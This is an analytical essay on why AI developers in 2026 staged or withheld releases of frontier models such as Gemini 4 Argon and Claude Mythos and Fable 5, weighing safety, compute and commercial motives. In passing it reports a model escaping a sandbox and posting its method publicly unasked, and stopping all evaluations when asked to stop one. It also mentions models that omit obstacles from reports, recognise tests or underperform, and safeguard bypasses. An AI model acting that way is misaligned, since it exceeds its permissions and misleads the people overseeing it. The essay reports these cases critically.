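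Failing to mention an obstacle is a fault in how a model reports its work, which is close to one of the two faults Jain named in September. GPT-6.1 may have misreported its work far more often, or lied outright where GPT-6.2 only omits things. OpenAI may also have been less willing to cancel a second Astra in a row. Anyone could check these explanations if OpenAI published all three models' scores on the same two evaluations, along with the score it required for release.

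Mowshowitz, who considers GPT-6 Astra already badly misaligned, sees a problem even in the results that did not change. If models are getting better at recognising tests, their scores increasingly overstate how well they behave, so an unchanged score could mean that behaviour outside the tests has become worse. On this view, a rule of "no worse than the last model" would allow a slow decline, because OpenAI would compare each new model only with one that had already passed.

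The evidence from September still counts after GPT-6.2's release, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch after a bad result, which few developers have done in public. But the release suggests that OpenAI cancelled that launch because it judged the level of deception too high, and that it has a good deal of discretion in deciding how much is too much.

### A fortnight for cyber defenders

Google released its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. The announcement of 30 September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described it as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Trusted cyber defenders got access first. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paid API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan, were to follow, with no date for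 everyone else.

Google has a clear safety argument for giving defenders access first. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders who get it early can fix their systems before attackers can use it to search them. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which describes the company's early-access scheme, lists among its priority groups governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, whose failure would hurt many other people.

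Early access is also a way to sell products. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says the scheme is for a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. A hospital that keeps its data with a rival cloud company needs protection just as much. Google may find its own customers easier to vet, and it can install its tools on their systems more quickly. But a scheme designed only to reduce harm would choose members by how much damage an attack on them could do, whichever cloud company they used.

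On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that it was coming to subscribers of both AI Ultra and the cheaper AI Pro plan. The defenders' head start had lasted 13 days. That may be enough time to find flaws in important software, but organisations often take longer to test and install a repair. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research between the stages of a release takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

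Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model. Google also tested how well its safeguards for cybersecurity and for chemistry and biology resist attempts to bypass them. Such tests can justify opening a model to the public because they are evidence about whether attackers could get the same dangerous help as defenders.

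Google did not rule out every danger it examined. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, but some parts were becoming automated, with humans still involved. It also considered whether Argon detected that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. A low score on a dangerous skill is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, so this doubt affects the other results too. None of this explains why cyber defenders got access first, since they have no special ability to protect against automated AI research or a model that hides its abilities.

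The order in which Google widened access after admitting defenders looks commercial. AI Ultra subscribers pay more than AI Pro subscribers but are no less likely to be criminals. Google may also have been short of chips for a new model and served its highest-paying customers first. To show that safety decided the 13 October date, Google would have to connect it to something that had changed since 30 September, such as repairs that defenders had completed or a test that its safeguards had newly passed.

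Google still restricts the part of the programme with the clearest link to safety. Only some Fairwind partners have access to versions of Gemini made for cybersecurity, which they can use in CodeMender, a Google tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. A safety motive explains this restriction better than it explains the brief delay for everyone else, because the restriction separates customers by what they need the model for and continued after the general launch. But exclusive access is also a valuable benefit to offer partners, so Google could also have a business motive. The terms on which it admits qualified defenders who aren't Cloud customers would be good evidence of which motive matters more.

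## A full example: Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and declined to sell it to the public. Nine weeks later it began selling the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Three days after that, it switched Fable off because of a US government order. Outsiders know more about these decisions than about most decisions of this kind, because an early draft leaked, Anthropic published long reports on its tests, and other groups checked some of its claims.

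### The draft that leaked in March

On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described one of them, a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with a few customers and blamed the leak on human error.

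In the draft, Anthropic gave two reasons for a slow release. It wrote that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and that it wanted to give organisations time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also wrote that the model was "very expensive for us to serve". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

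No critic had yet accused Anthropic of hiding a shortage of chips, so the company had no need to invent a safety story in reply. It also had little to gain from telling customers that the model would be expensive, which makes that claim believable. But staff wrote the draft for publication, so it isn't a record of executives' private discussions. If the draft described the real plan, Anthropic expected to hold the model back until it was cheaper to run, regardless of the safety test results.

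Anthropic had reason to worry about misuse. Nolan reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude Code to get into roughly 30 organisations before the company noticed and banned the accounts. There is also a hint of commercial interest in the leaked files, which describe plans for a retreat in the English countryside where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

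### What Anthropic found before it decided

In the system card of 7 April, Anthropic attributed its decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. Mythos Preview could find zero-days (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it could also write a working attack with very little human steering.

One test used an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, had discovered, and asked it 250 times to turn a crash into an attack. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. But almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, and Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. The test therefore shows a big improvement over Opus 4.6, but it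 does not show that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary user's browser.

Anthropic adds in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the card, Anthropic assessed four risks under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developer's wishes, and automated research. Cyberattacks are not among them, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low overall.

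The footnote is mild evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because a company looking for an excuse would have been glad to say that its safety rules required the restriction. It also means that Anthropic used its own discretion, and that no rule set in advance what would end the restriction. Anthropic did write that it planned to block prohibited uses, such as making computer worms, in future general-release models with strong cyber skills. It also planned to block riskier dual uses, such as developing exploits, in many or most cases. Outsiders therefore knew what kind of safeguards to expect, but not how well they would have to work for the restriction to end.

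### Six weeks of use inside the company

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. For the first time, the company had held a model back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour safety review. Staff ran about a dozen sets of quick tests in parallel, found no sign that the model had hidden goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

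The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's evaluations.

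Anthropic corrected Mythos's training and kept using the model. If it had withheld Mythos mainly because the model might act dangerously on its own, it probably would not have given staff access after a single day of checks, or let them keep using it after such incidents. Anthropic said it feared misuse by outsiders, which is consistent with letting employees use the model freely.

But a company that wanted a private advantage would also have let its staff use the model while competitors could not. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that its overall research progress sped up by less than a factor of two, because new ideas still have to be tested with scarce computing power. Even so, a few months of exclusive use gave it some advantage.

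### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Quartz (2026), the partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Amazon's cloud division and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic also admitted open-source projects. Its terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, so that defenders could work freely.

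A chip shortage does not easily explain the limit on what customers could use the model for. A token costs as much to produce for a bank's security team as for its marketing department, so a developer that only needed to save capacity would cap the number of tokens and let customers decide how to use them. When OpenAI was short of chips for GPT-4.5, it charged a high price and gave access first to the subscribers who paid most. Anthropic also set a high price, reportedly $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but being willing to pay it was not enough to get access.

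Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. At the preview's prices, that would buy

$100 million ÷ $125 = 800 billion output tokens

or four trillion input tokens. A company that was turning away paying work for lack of capacity would have found that a real sacrifice, if partners used all of it. But the credits also let some of the world's largest companies build their security work around Claude at little or no cost, so Anthropic could expect to earn some of the money back.

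The choice of partners fits both a safety motive and a business one. Apple, Microsoft and Google maintain software that billions of people depend on, so giving them early access protects many others. They are also customers any AI company would want. On the first day of restricted access, a small group of users got into the model without permission. Anthropic said the breach was limited to an outside vendor's systems.

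### AISLE's test with small models

A safety argument for withholding Mythos works only if the model can do something that attackers could not already do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive Mythos's abilities were. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws.

AISLE began with the best-known example from Anthropic's announcement, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take complete control of some machines. Its researchers gave eight small or cheap models the faulty function, explained what the code did and which value came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

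The same models did much worse on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Their prompt included a hint about which kind of arithmetic error to consider. One model worked out the whole problem, one solved part of it, and another described the code as robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw when shown the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then ran seven models on the original and repaired code, most of them three times on each. The models found the flaw in the original every time but also raised a false alarm in 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired code. Only OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model was right in every run.

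False alarms matter because flaws are rare. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are faulty (both numbers are invented). A model that caught every fault and raised false alarms at AISLE's rate would report about

10 + 9,990 × 13/19 ≈ 6,850

functions, and only one report in 685 would be real. This exaggerates the problem, since a repaired function looks more like a faulty one than ordinary code does. Fort's own answer is that a well-designed system around the model can filter out the mistakes. He may be right, but such a system is also what his company offers.

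AISLE did not ask the models to search a whole program or carry out an attack. Mythos had overcome a space limit in its FreeBSD attack by splitting the instructions across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several suggested other methods, which AISLE did not try. Fort accepts that this kind of inventiveness may set Mythos apart. When Semgrep, another security company, pointed several models at the right files without hints, none found either flaw.

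### What the British government measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on whole attacks instead of isolated pieces of code. The main exercise in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

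The model succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI's network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed to complete a second network, based on industrial equipment.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace.

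AISLE's and AISI's findings are compatible. Cheap models can often recognise a flaw once they are shown where to look, while Mythos could carry out a long attack on a weak network by itself. The second ability is much more useful to a criminal with few skills. AISI also had no product competing with Anthropic's, so its results deserve more weight than AISLE's in judging how dangerous Mythos was.

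GPT-5.5 is a bigger problem for Anthropic's case, because it did nearly as well as Mythos in some of these tests and OpenAI released it to the public while Mythos was still restricted. The restriction then protected the public somewhat less than it had in early April, but Anthropic kept it in place. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos only to preserve its lead, it would have had reason to start selling the model as soon as a rival came close, though a shortage of chips might have prevented that.

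### Who blamed a shortage of chips

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was holding off on a wider release until it could serve the model reliably. According to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic lacked the infrastructure to train and run a model of that size. Amodei denied that compute was the obstacle.

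OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors' money, so it had good reason to tell them that Anthropic had too few chips rather than a model too powerful to sell. It was also wrong about training, which Anthropic had finished by March. But the shortage was real, since Anthropic had begun rationing Claude at busy hours that month. The Financial Times had no obvious stake, so its report is stronger evidence than OpenAI's memo.

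Amodei's denial and OpenAI's accusation are both weak evidence. Admitting a shortage would have weakened Anthropic's safety claim and worried customers shortly before the company sold shares. The leaked draft also casts doubt on his denial, because it said efficiency had to improve before general release. The draft and the denial can be reconciled if Anthropic expected its safeguards to take longer than its work on efficiency. In that case it did have a capacity problem, but solving it sooner would not have brought the release forward.

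Other sceptics thought Anthropic was protecting the model from distillation. A few vetted partners are far easier to watch than the thousands of fraudulent accounts it had complained about in February. This theory also explains why Anthropic would want a limited release even if it had plenty of chips. It doesn't explain why the partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, since Apple and JPMorgan were not going to distill it for a Chinese competitor.

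All these explanations have the same structure. If Anthropic needed both adequate safeguards and affordable serving before it could release the model, then

release date = the later of (date the safeguards were ready, date serving was affordable)

Outsiders see only the release date. To know which condition caused the wait, they would have to know when Anthropic met the other one.

### Fable 5 and the 60% price cut

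On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the underlying model was the same for both. They differed from each other, and from the April preview, as follows:

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 (June) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $25 | $10 | $10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $125 | $50 | $50 |
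| Who could use it | Selected partners | Anyone | Selected partners |
| Risky cybersecurity requests | Monitored but not blocked | Handed to the weaker Opus 4.8 | Cyber safeguards lifted |

Both prices had fallen by the same proportion:

(25 − 10) ÷ 25 = (125 − 50) ÷ 125 = 60%

If Anthropic's profit margin stayed the same, its cost of serving each token also fell by 60%. The margin may well have changed, because a company can charge a few eager partners more than the public. Still, a price cut this large suggests that Anthropic had done much of the efficiency work the draft had called for. It had also gained many more chips through its deal with SpaceX in May.

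The safeguards were also new. Opus 4.6 had none that blocked cyberattacks. In its launch post, Anthropic repeated its April statement that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and said it now had them. Fable's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in that test tried to evade them. In a separate programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards in general, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

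Cheaper serving, more chips, new safeguards and a classifier meant to catch distillation all arrived between 7 April and 9 June. Each motive would have led Anthropic to release the model at about this time, so the release date doesn't show which one decided the matter. People who think it was the shortage can cite the price, while those who believe Anthropic can cite the classifiers.

The way Anthropic sold Fable is more informative, because the company was still short of capacity. API customers had full access from the first day. Subscribers were to have Fable at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. Anthropic gave demand and capacity as the reasons. So in June it handled a shortage in the usual way, with prices and temporary limits, and kept access open to everyone. The shortage in April was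 worse, but Anthropic could have handled it the same way, with a higher price and tighter caps. Instead it excluded nearly everyone, which suggests that something other than capacity was preventing a wider release.

Mythos 5 allows a clearer comparison. It runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 and has the same price, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic sold one to everybody and the other only to selected partners. Fear of distillation can't explain much of the difference either, because anyone who wanted to copy the model's general abilities could try to do so through Fable. More than 95% of Fable sessions triggered no safeguard, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. From the first day, Anthropic denied Fable's users help with cyberattacks and with most biology and chemistry, which is what a developer worried about misuse would do.

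Commercial pressure probably favoured release. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. A company courting investors would want to show them its best product and avoid safeguards that annoyed paying customers. But Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, even if that meant diverting some legitimate scientific work. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad.

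Anthropic kept the division when it updated both models on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, and Fable's base price stayed the same, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that for the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before its release. AISI's absence is weak evidence about why Anthropic limits who can use Mythos, but it left outsiders without their most useful independent source on whether the danger still justified the limit.

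### The order to suspend access

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable went on sale, Anthropic received the government's export control directive, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply immediately. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known time the United States had used export controls in this way.

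MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that, by Anthropic's account, the government issued the directive because it had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Before that, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac, the Trump administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

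Anthropic disagreed publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Anthropic wrote that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nearly all new releases by the leading developers would stop.

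AISLE had said something similar about Mythos in April, and Anthropic now had an interest in saying it too. Anthropic's April and June positions are consistent if the flaws in the Amazon report were simple, because it had never claimed that only Mythos could find simple flaws. But a reader who discounts the April warning because it made the model look impressive should also discount the June reassurance, because Anthropic was trying to get the product back on sale.

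The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* lists the API and Claude Code among the services Anthropic reopened on 1 July. According to MLex's summary, the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations.

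Anthropic wanted to sell the model during those 19 days but the law stopped it, so its motives don't explain why customers had no access. The order also makes later restrictions on Mythos 5 harder to explain. Before 12 June, Anthropic could choose its own partners, though it was already consulting the government about them. If a foreign hospital couldn't get Mythos 5 in July, the reason may have been the terms of the clearance and not Anthropic's view of the hospital. Access varied by country because of the US government, though an observer who noticed only the variation might have suspected that Anthropic feared foreign lawsuits.

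### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also followed a government request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. No directive compelled OpenAI to agree, but the government had just shown that it could take a leading model off the market within hours, so the company could guess that refusing might lead to a similar order.

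OpenAI had also cited unforeseen risks, but it rated Sol below its own risk threshold and did not want such approvals to become routine. It would most likely have released Sol more widely without the request, so the request was probably the deciding reason. The limited release is therefore weak evidence of how cautious OpenAI would be when deciding on its own.

From the outside, OpenAI's restriction looked like the response of a developer worried by its own tests, because it admitted vetted customers first and widened access later. Project Glasswing had looked similar in April, but Anthropic chose that arrangement itself. Anyone judging a staged release after June 2026 has to find out whether officials asked for it before treating it as a sign of the developer's concern.

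### A verdict on each motive

**Safety** alone was probably enough reason to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April. Anthropic had specific findings before it decided, AISI confirmed that the model was unusually capable, and the partners' terms restricted what they could do with it. By rough judgement, there is perhaps an 80% chance that Anthropic would still have withheld the model if it had had unlimited chips. The evidence that safety was enough is stronger for Mythos 5, because its restriction lasted longer than the high price and paying was not enough to get access.

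A shortage of **compute** was probably enough to prevent an ordinary launch in April, but not to produce the restriction that Anthropic chose. Without any safety concern, there is perhaps a 70% chance that the company would still have delayed the model, capped its use or charged a very high price. It would have been much less likely to admit only cyber defenders and forbid them to use the model for anything but defense. Either compute or safety alone would therefore probably have been enough reason to withhold Mythos Preview, but the terms of the restriction point to safety. In June, compute was clearly the deciding reason for the temporary limits on subscribers. Outsiders could tell which condition had held up the release if Anthropic published the model's monthly serving costs for that spring and the date its classifiers first passed its tests.

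**Legal and reputational risk** is the explanation with the least evidence. A company whose model helped criminals shut down a hospital could expect lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the system card cites a regulatory definition of catastrophic risk that includes a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic must have considered this. But no lawsuit preceded the restriction, and in April the company did not base it on national or legal borders. The risk may have strengthened the case for caution without being the deciding factor.

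The restriction gave Anthropic several **commercial advantages**, including publicity, close ties with very large customers, protection against distillation and some weeks in which its staff had a better model than anyone else's. *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who suspected that the emphasis on safety was meant to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. These benefits made the restriction easier to accept, but they are a weak explanation for it, because Anthropic gave up most of them within nine weeks by selling nearly the same model to everyone at less than half the price. The commercial motive is more convincing for Fable's limits on AI development, which Anthropic applied to careful competitors as well as careless ones.

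## How far to rely on a voluntary restriction

In April 2026, a hospital would have been wrong to put off repairs to its old servers until autumn just because Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, and it did nearly as well as Mythos in some of the same attack tests. Before relying on the restriction, the hospital would have needed some idea of what would end it, how long the repairs would take, and whether other developers were also withholding similar models.

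### What ends each kind of restriction

A cap that exists because chips are scarce ends when new capacity arrives, but it can also end if the developer shifts existing capacity to customers. In a leaked letter quoted in AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If so, less than 30% serves customers, and giving them another ten percentage points would raise their supply by at least a third.

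A restriction that protects a commercial lead loses its purpose when a rival releases an equally good model. In late June 2026, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. If the rival publishes its model's weights, other people may be able to remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute. The first developer's restriction could then protect hardly anyone, even if the developer kept it fully in place.

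A developer that restricts access for fear of lawsuits may lift the restriction if the law changes. If Congress made compliance with a federal AI law a defence against damages claims, a developer could drop any precaution that the law did not require without risking damages. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing such a defence. Even under today's law, fear of lawsuits is a weak motive for preventing disasters that would cost more than the company owns.

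Safety restrictions should match the level of danger most closely, but they may be the hardest for outsiders to predict because they depend on the developer's own rules and its view of the race with other developers. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, but it could accept similar results next time.

An overdetermined restriction is hard to diagnose but comparatively good to rely on. Suppose a safety concern and a chip shortage each have a 50% chance of ending within a year, independently of each other (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). If either is enough to keep the restriction in place, the chance that it ends within the year is

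0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the developer would hold back only when it had both reasons, the chance is 75%. Real motives are seldom independent, though. A rival's release can remove both a developer's commercial lead and its fear of starting a race at once.

How long a restriction needs to last matters as much as the developer's motive for it. A restriction with a 10% chance of ending each month has a 73% chance of lasting three months, but only a 28% chance of lasting a year. It might be reasonable to rely on such a restriction while installing an urgent repair, but not while replacing a hospital's computers.

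### Whether profit makes a restriction last

Sceptics say a safeguard that depends on profit will disappear when the profit does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that governments have to change what is profitable because "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down.

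In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that Karpf was answering, Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that competition can also encourage safety. When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

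If restraint helps a developer recruit, the developer can benefit from it and will have a reason to continue when its leaders change. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there. Rivals may then copy a practice that recruits don't really care about. Mowshowitz worries more that rivals may copy one that is popular but does too little.

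There is some evidence that profitable restrictions last. OpenAI has kept the weights of its leading models private since 2020, which protects its sales. In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train a model without adequate safety measures. Keeping that pledge could have put the company behind its competitors, and it dropped the pledge in less than two and a half years. When a restriction loses money, executives have to defend it again every time results disappoint.

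However, a developer that profits from a restriction will tend to restrict what is profitable to restrict. In November 2026 Anthropic decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, while its CEO, Amodei, proposed 60 to 90 days for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors, who had first been able to buy the company's shares less than two weeks earlier. Amodei said the wait might get longer. A company acting alone has a reason to choose a shorter wait than it would accept for the whole industry, because its rivals don't have to wait. The gap therefore shows how much competition limited Anthropic's voluntary protection, but not that Amodei was insincere.

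### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and disclosure. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed.

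OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

17% × 16 ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

Weight security matters for almost every other restriction, because a thief who has the weights can ignore usage caps, waitlists and classifiers.

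The method can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work and kept quiet about it. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for most subjects, since details can help an attacker. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies broke them. But someone who relies on a promise needs to be able to check it. A year after the first commitments, MIT Technology Review had similarly found more testing for dangerous behaviour but no meaningful transparency or accountability.

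### Rules that companies can change

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting the requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

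There is a sensible argument for the clause, since refusing dangerous help prevents less harm when a rival's model already gives it. But the clause makes OpenAI's standards depend on the least careful company that can build a similar model. If several developers had such a clause, each could relax its standards a little after another did and still truthfully say that it was responding to the market. OpenAI's conditions slow this process and make it easier to see for customers and officials who are watching for it.

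Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the pledge about training and separated what Anthropic would do alone, such as publishing regular reports on its models' risks, from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead.

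Anthropic judges both conditions itself. If it decides that it is level with OpenAI, the promise to delay doesn't apply, however dangerous its next model is. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, and a modest promise that a company will keep is more useful than a strong one that it will abandon under pressure. But anyone who had relied on the old pledge, such as an official deciding whether to propose a law, had already lost its protection when they read the announcement.

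Anthropic has since done more than its policy seems to require. According to The Straits Times, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and said no safety incident had prompted it to do so. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much such measures would slow AI down. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and waiting 60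 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress.

### The disputed deadline for Mythos

Critics accused Anthropic of missing a deadline under version 3 of its policy within weeks of adopting it. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its earlier risk analysis if it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also required Anthropic to publish this discussion within 30 days if it used a model internally that it judged to pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

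Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, 42 days before the company published its discussion on 7 April. Some partners had also been using the model for weeks by then. The critics argued that giving partners access was already a public deployment, because Anthropic seemed to treat its limited release in April as one.

Someone outside Anthropic replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, which they could not do in April either. Anthropic's wording in April might have been left over from a plan for a general release. On the 30-day rule, Anthropic had judged the risk from the model's own behaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models, so it could argue that the risk was not "significant". The policy also set no deadline for that judgement.

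The critics have the better case on the partners, since it is hard to see why a release to some outside companies would count and an earlier release to others would not. The 30-day rule is too vague to settle either way. The delay itself probably did little harm. The case matters to how far people can rely on a voluntary restriction because Anthropic wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided when it applied. In 2024 Kembery and Reed had advised developers to define words such as "public" and "trusted third-parties" carefully, so that watchdogs could tell when a company broke its own procedure.

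### Use inside the company

Most restrictions on access apply to customers, and the developer's own staff can use a model for months before anyone else. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, lists five reasons why insiders may have better AI than outsiders:

- The developer never releases its best model, or offers it only to a few partners.
- It releases the model late.
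- It adds refusals and other safeguards that don't bind its staff.
- It charges prices or sets rate limits that outsiders can't work with.
- It lets staff retrain the model for a particular task but doesn't let outsiders do so.

The essay predicts that public models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones. This delay matters more as AI speeds up AI research. In one projection, insiders in February 2029 have AI that makes software research 84 times faster. Outsiders get a speedup of 9 times if their models are three months behind, and 3.3 times if they are six months behind. The essay says this probably exaggerates the gap, because outsiders would use AI for other kinds of work too. The projection also depends on very fast progress, but even a much smaller gap would leave outside researchers studying models that the developer had already replaced.

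Safeguards meant for the public can also hinder the people who check on a developer. Contributors to the discussion below the essay said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to a version of Fable without its limits on AI research. METR, another evaluator, had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without such safeguards by arrangement with OpenAI.

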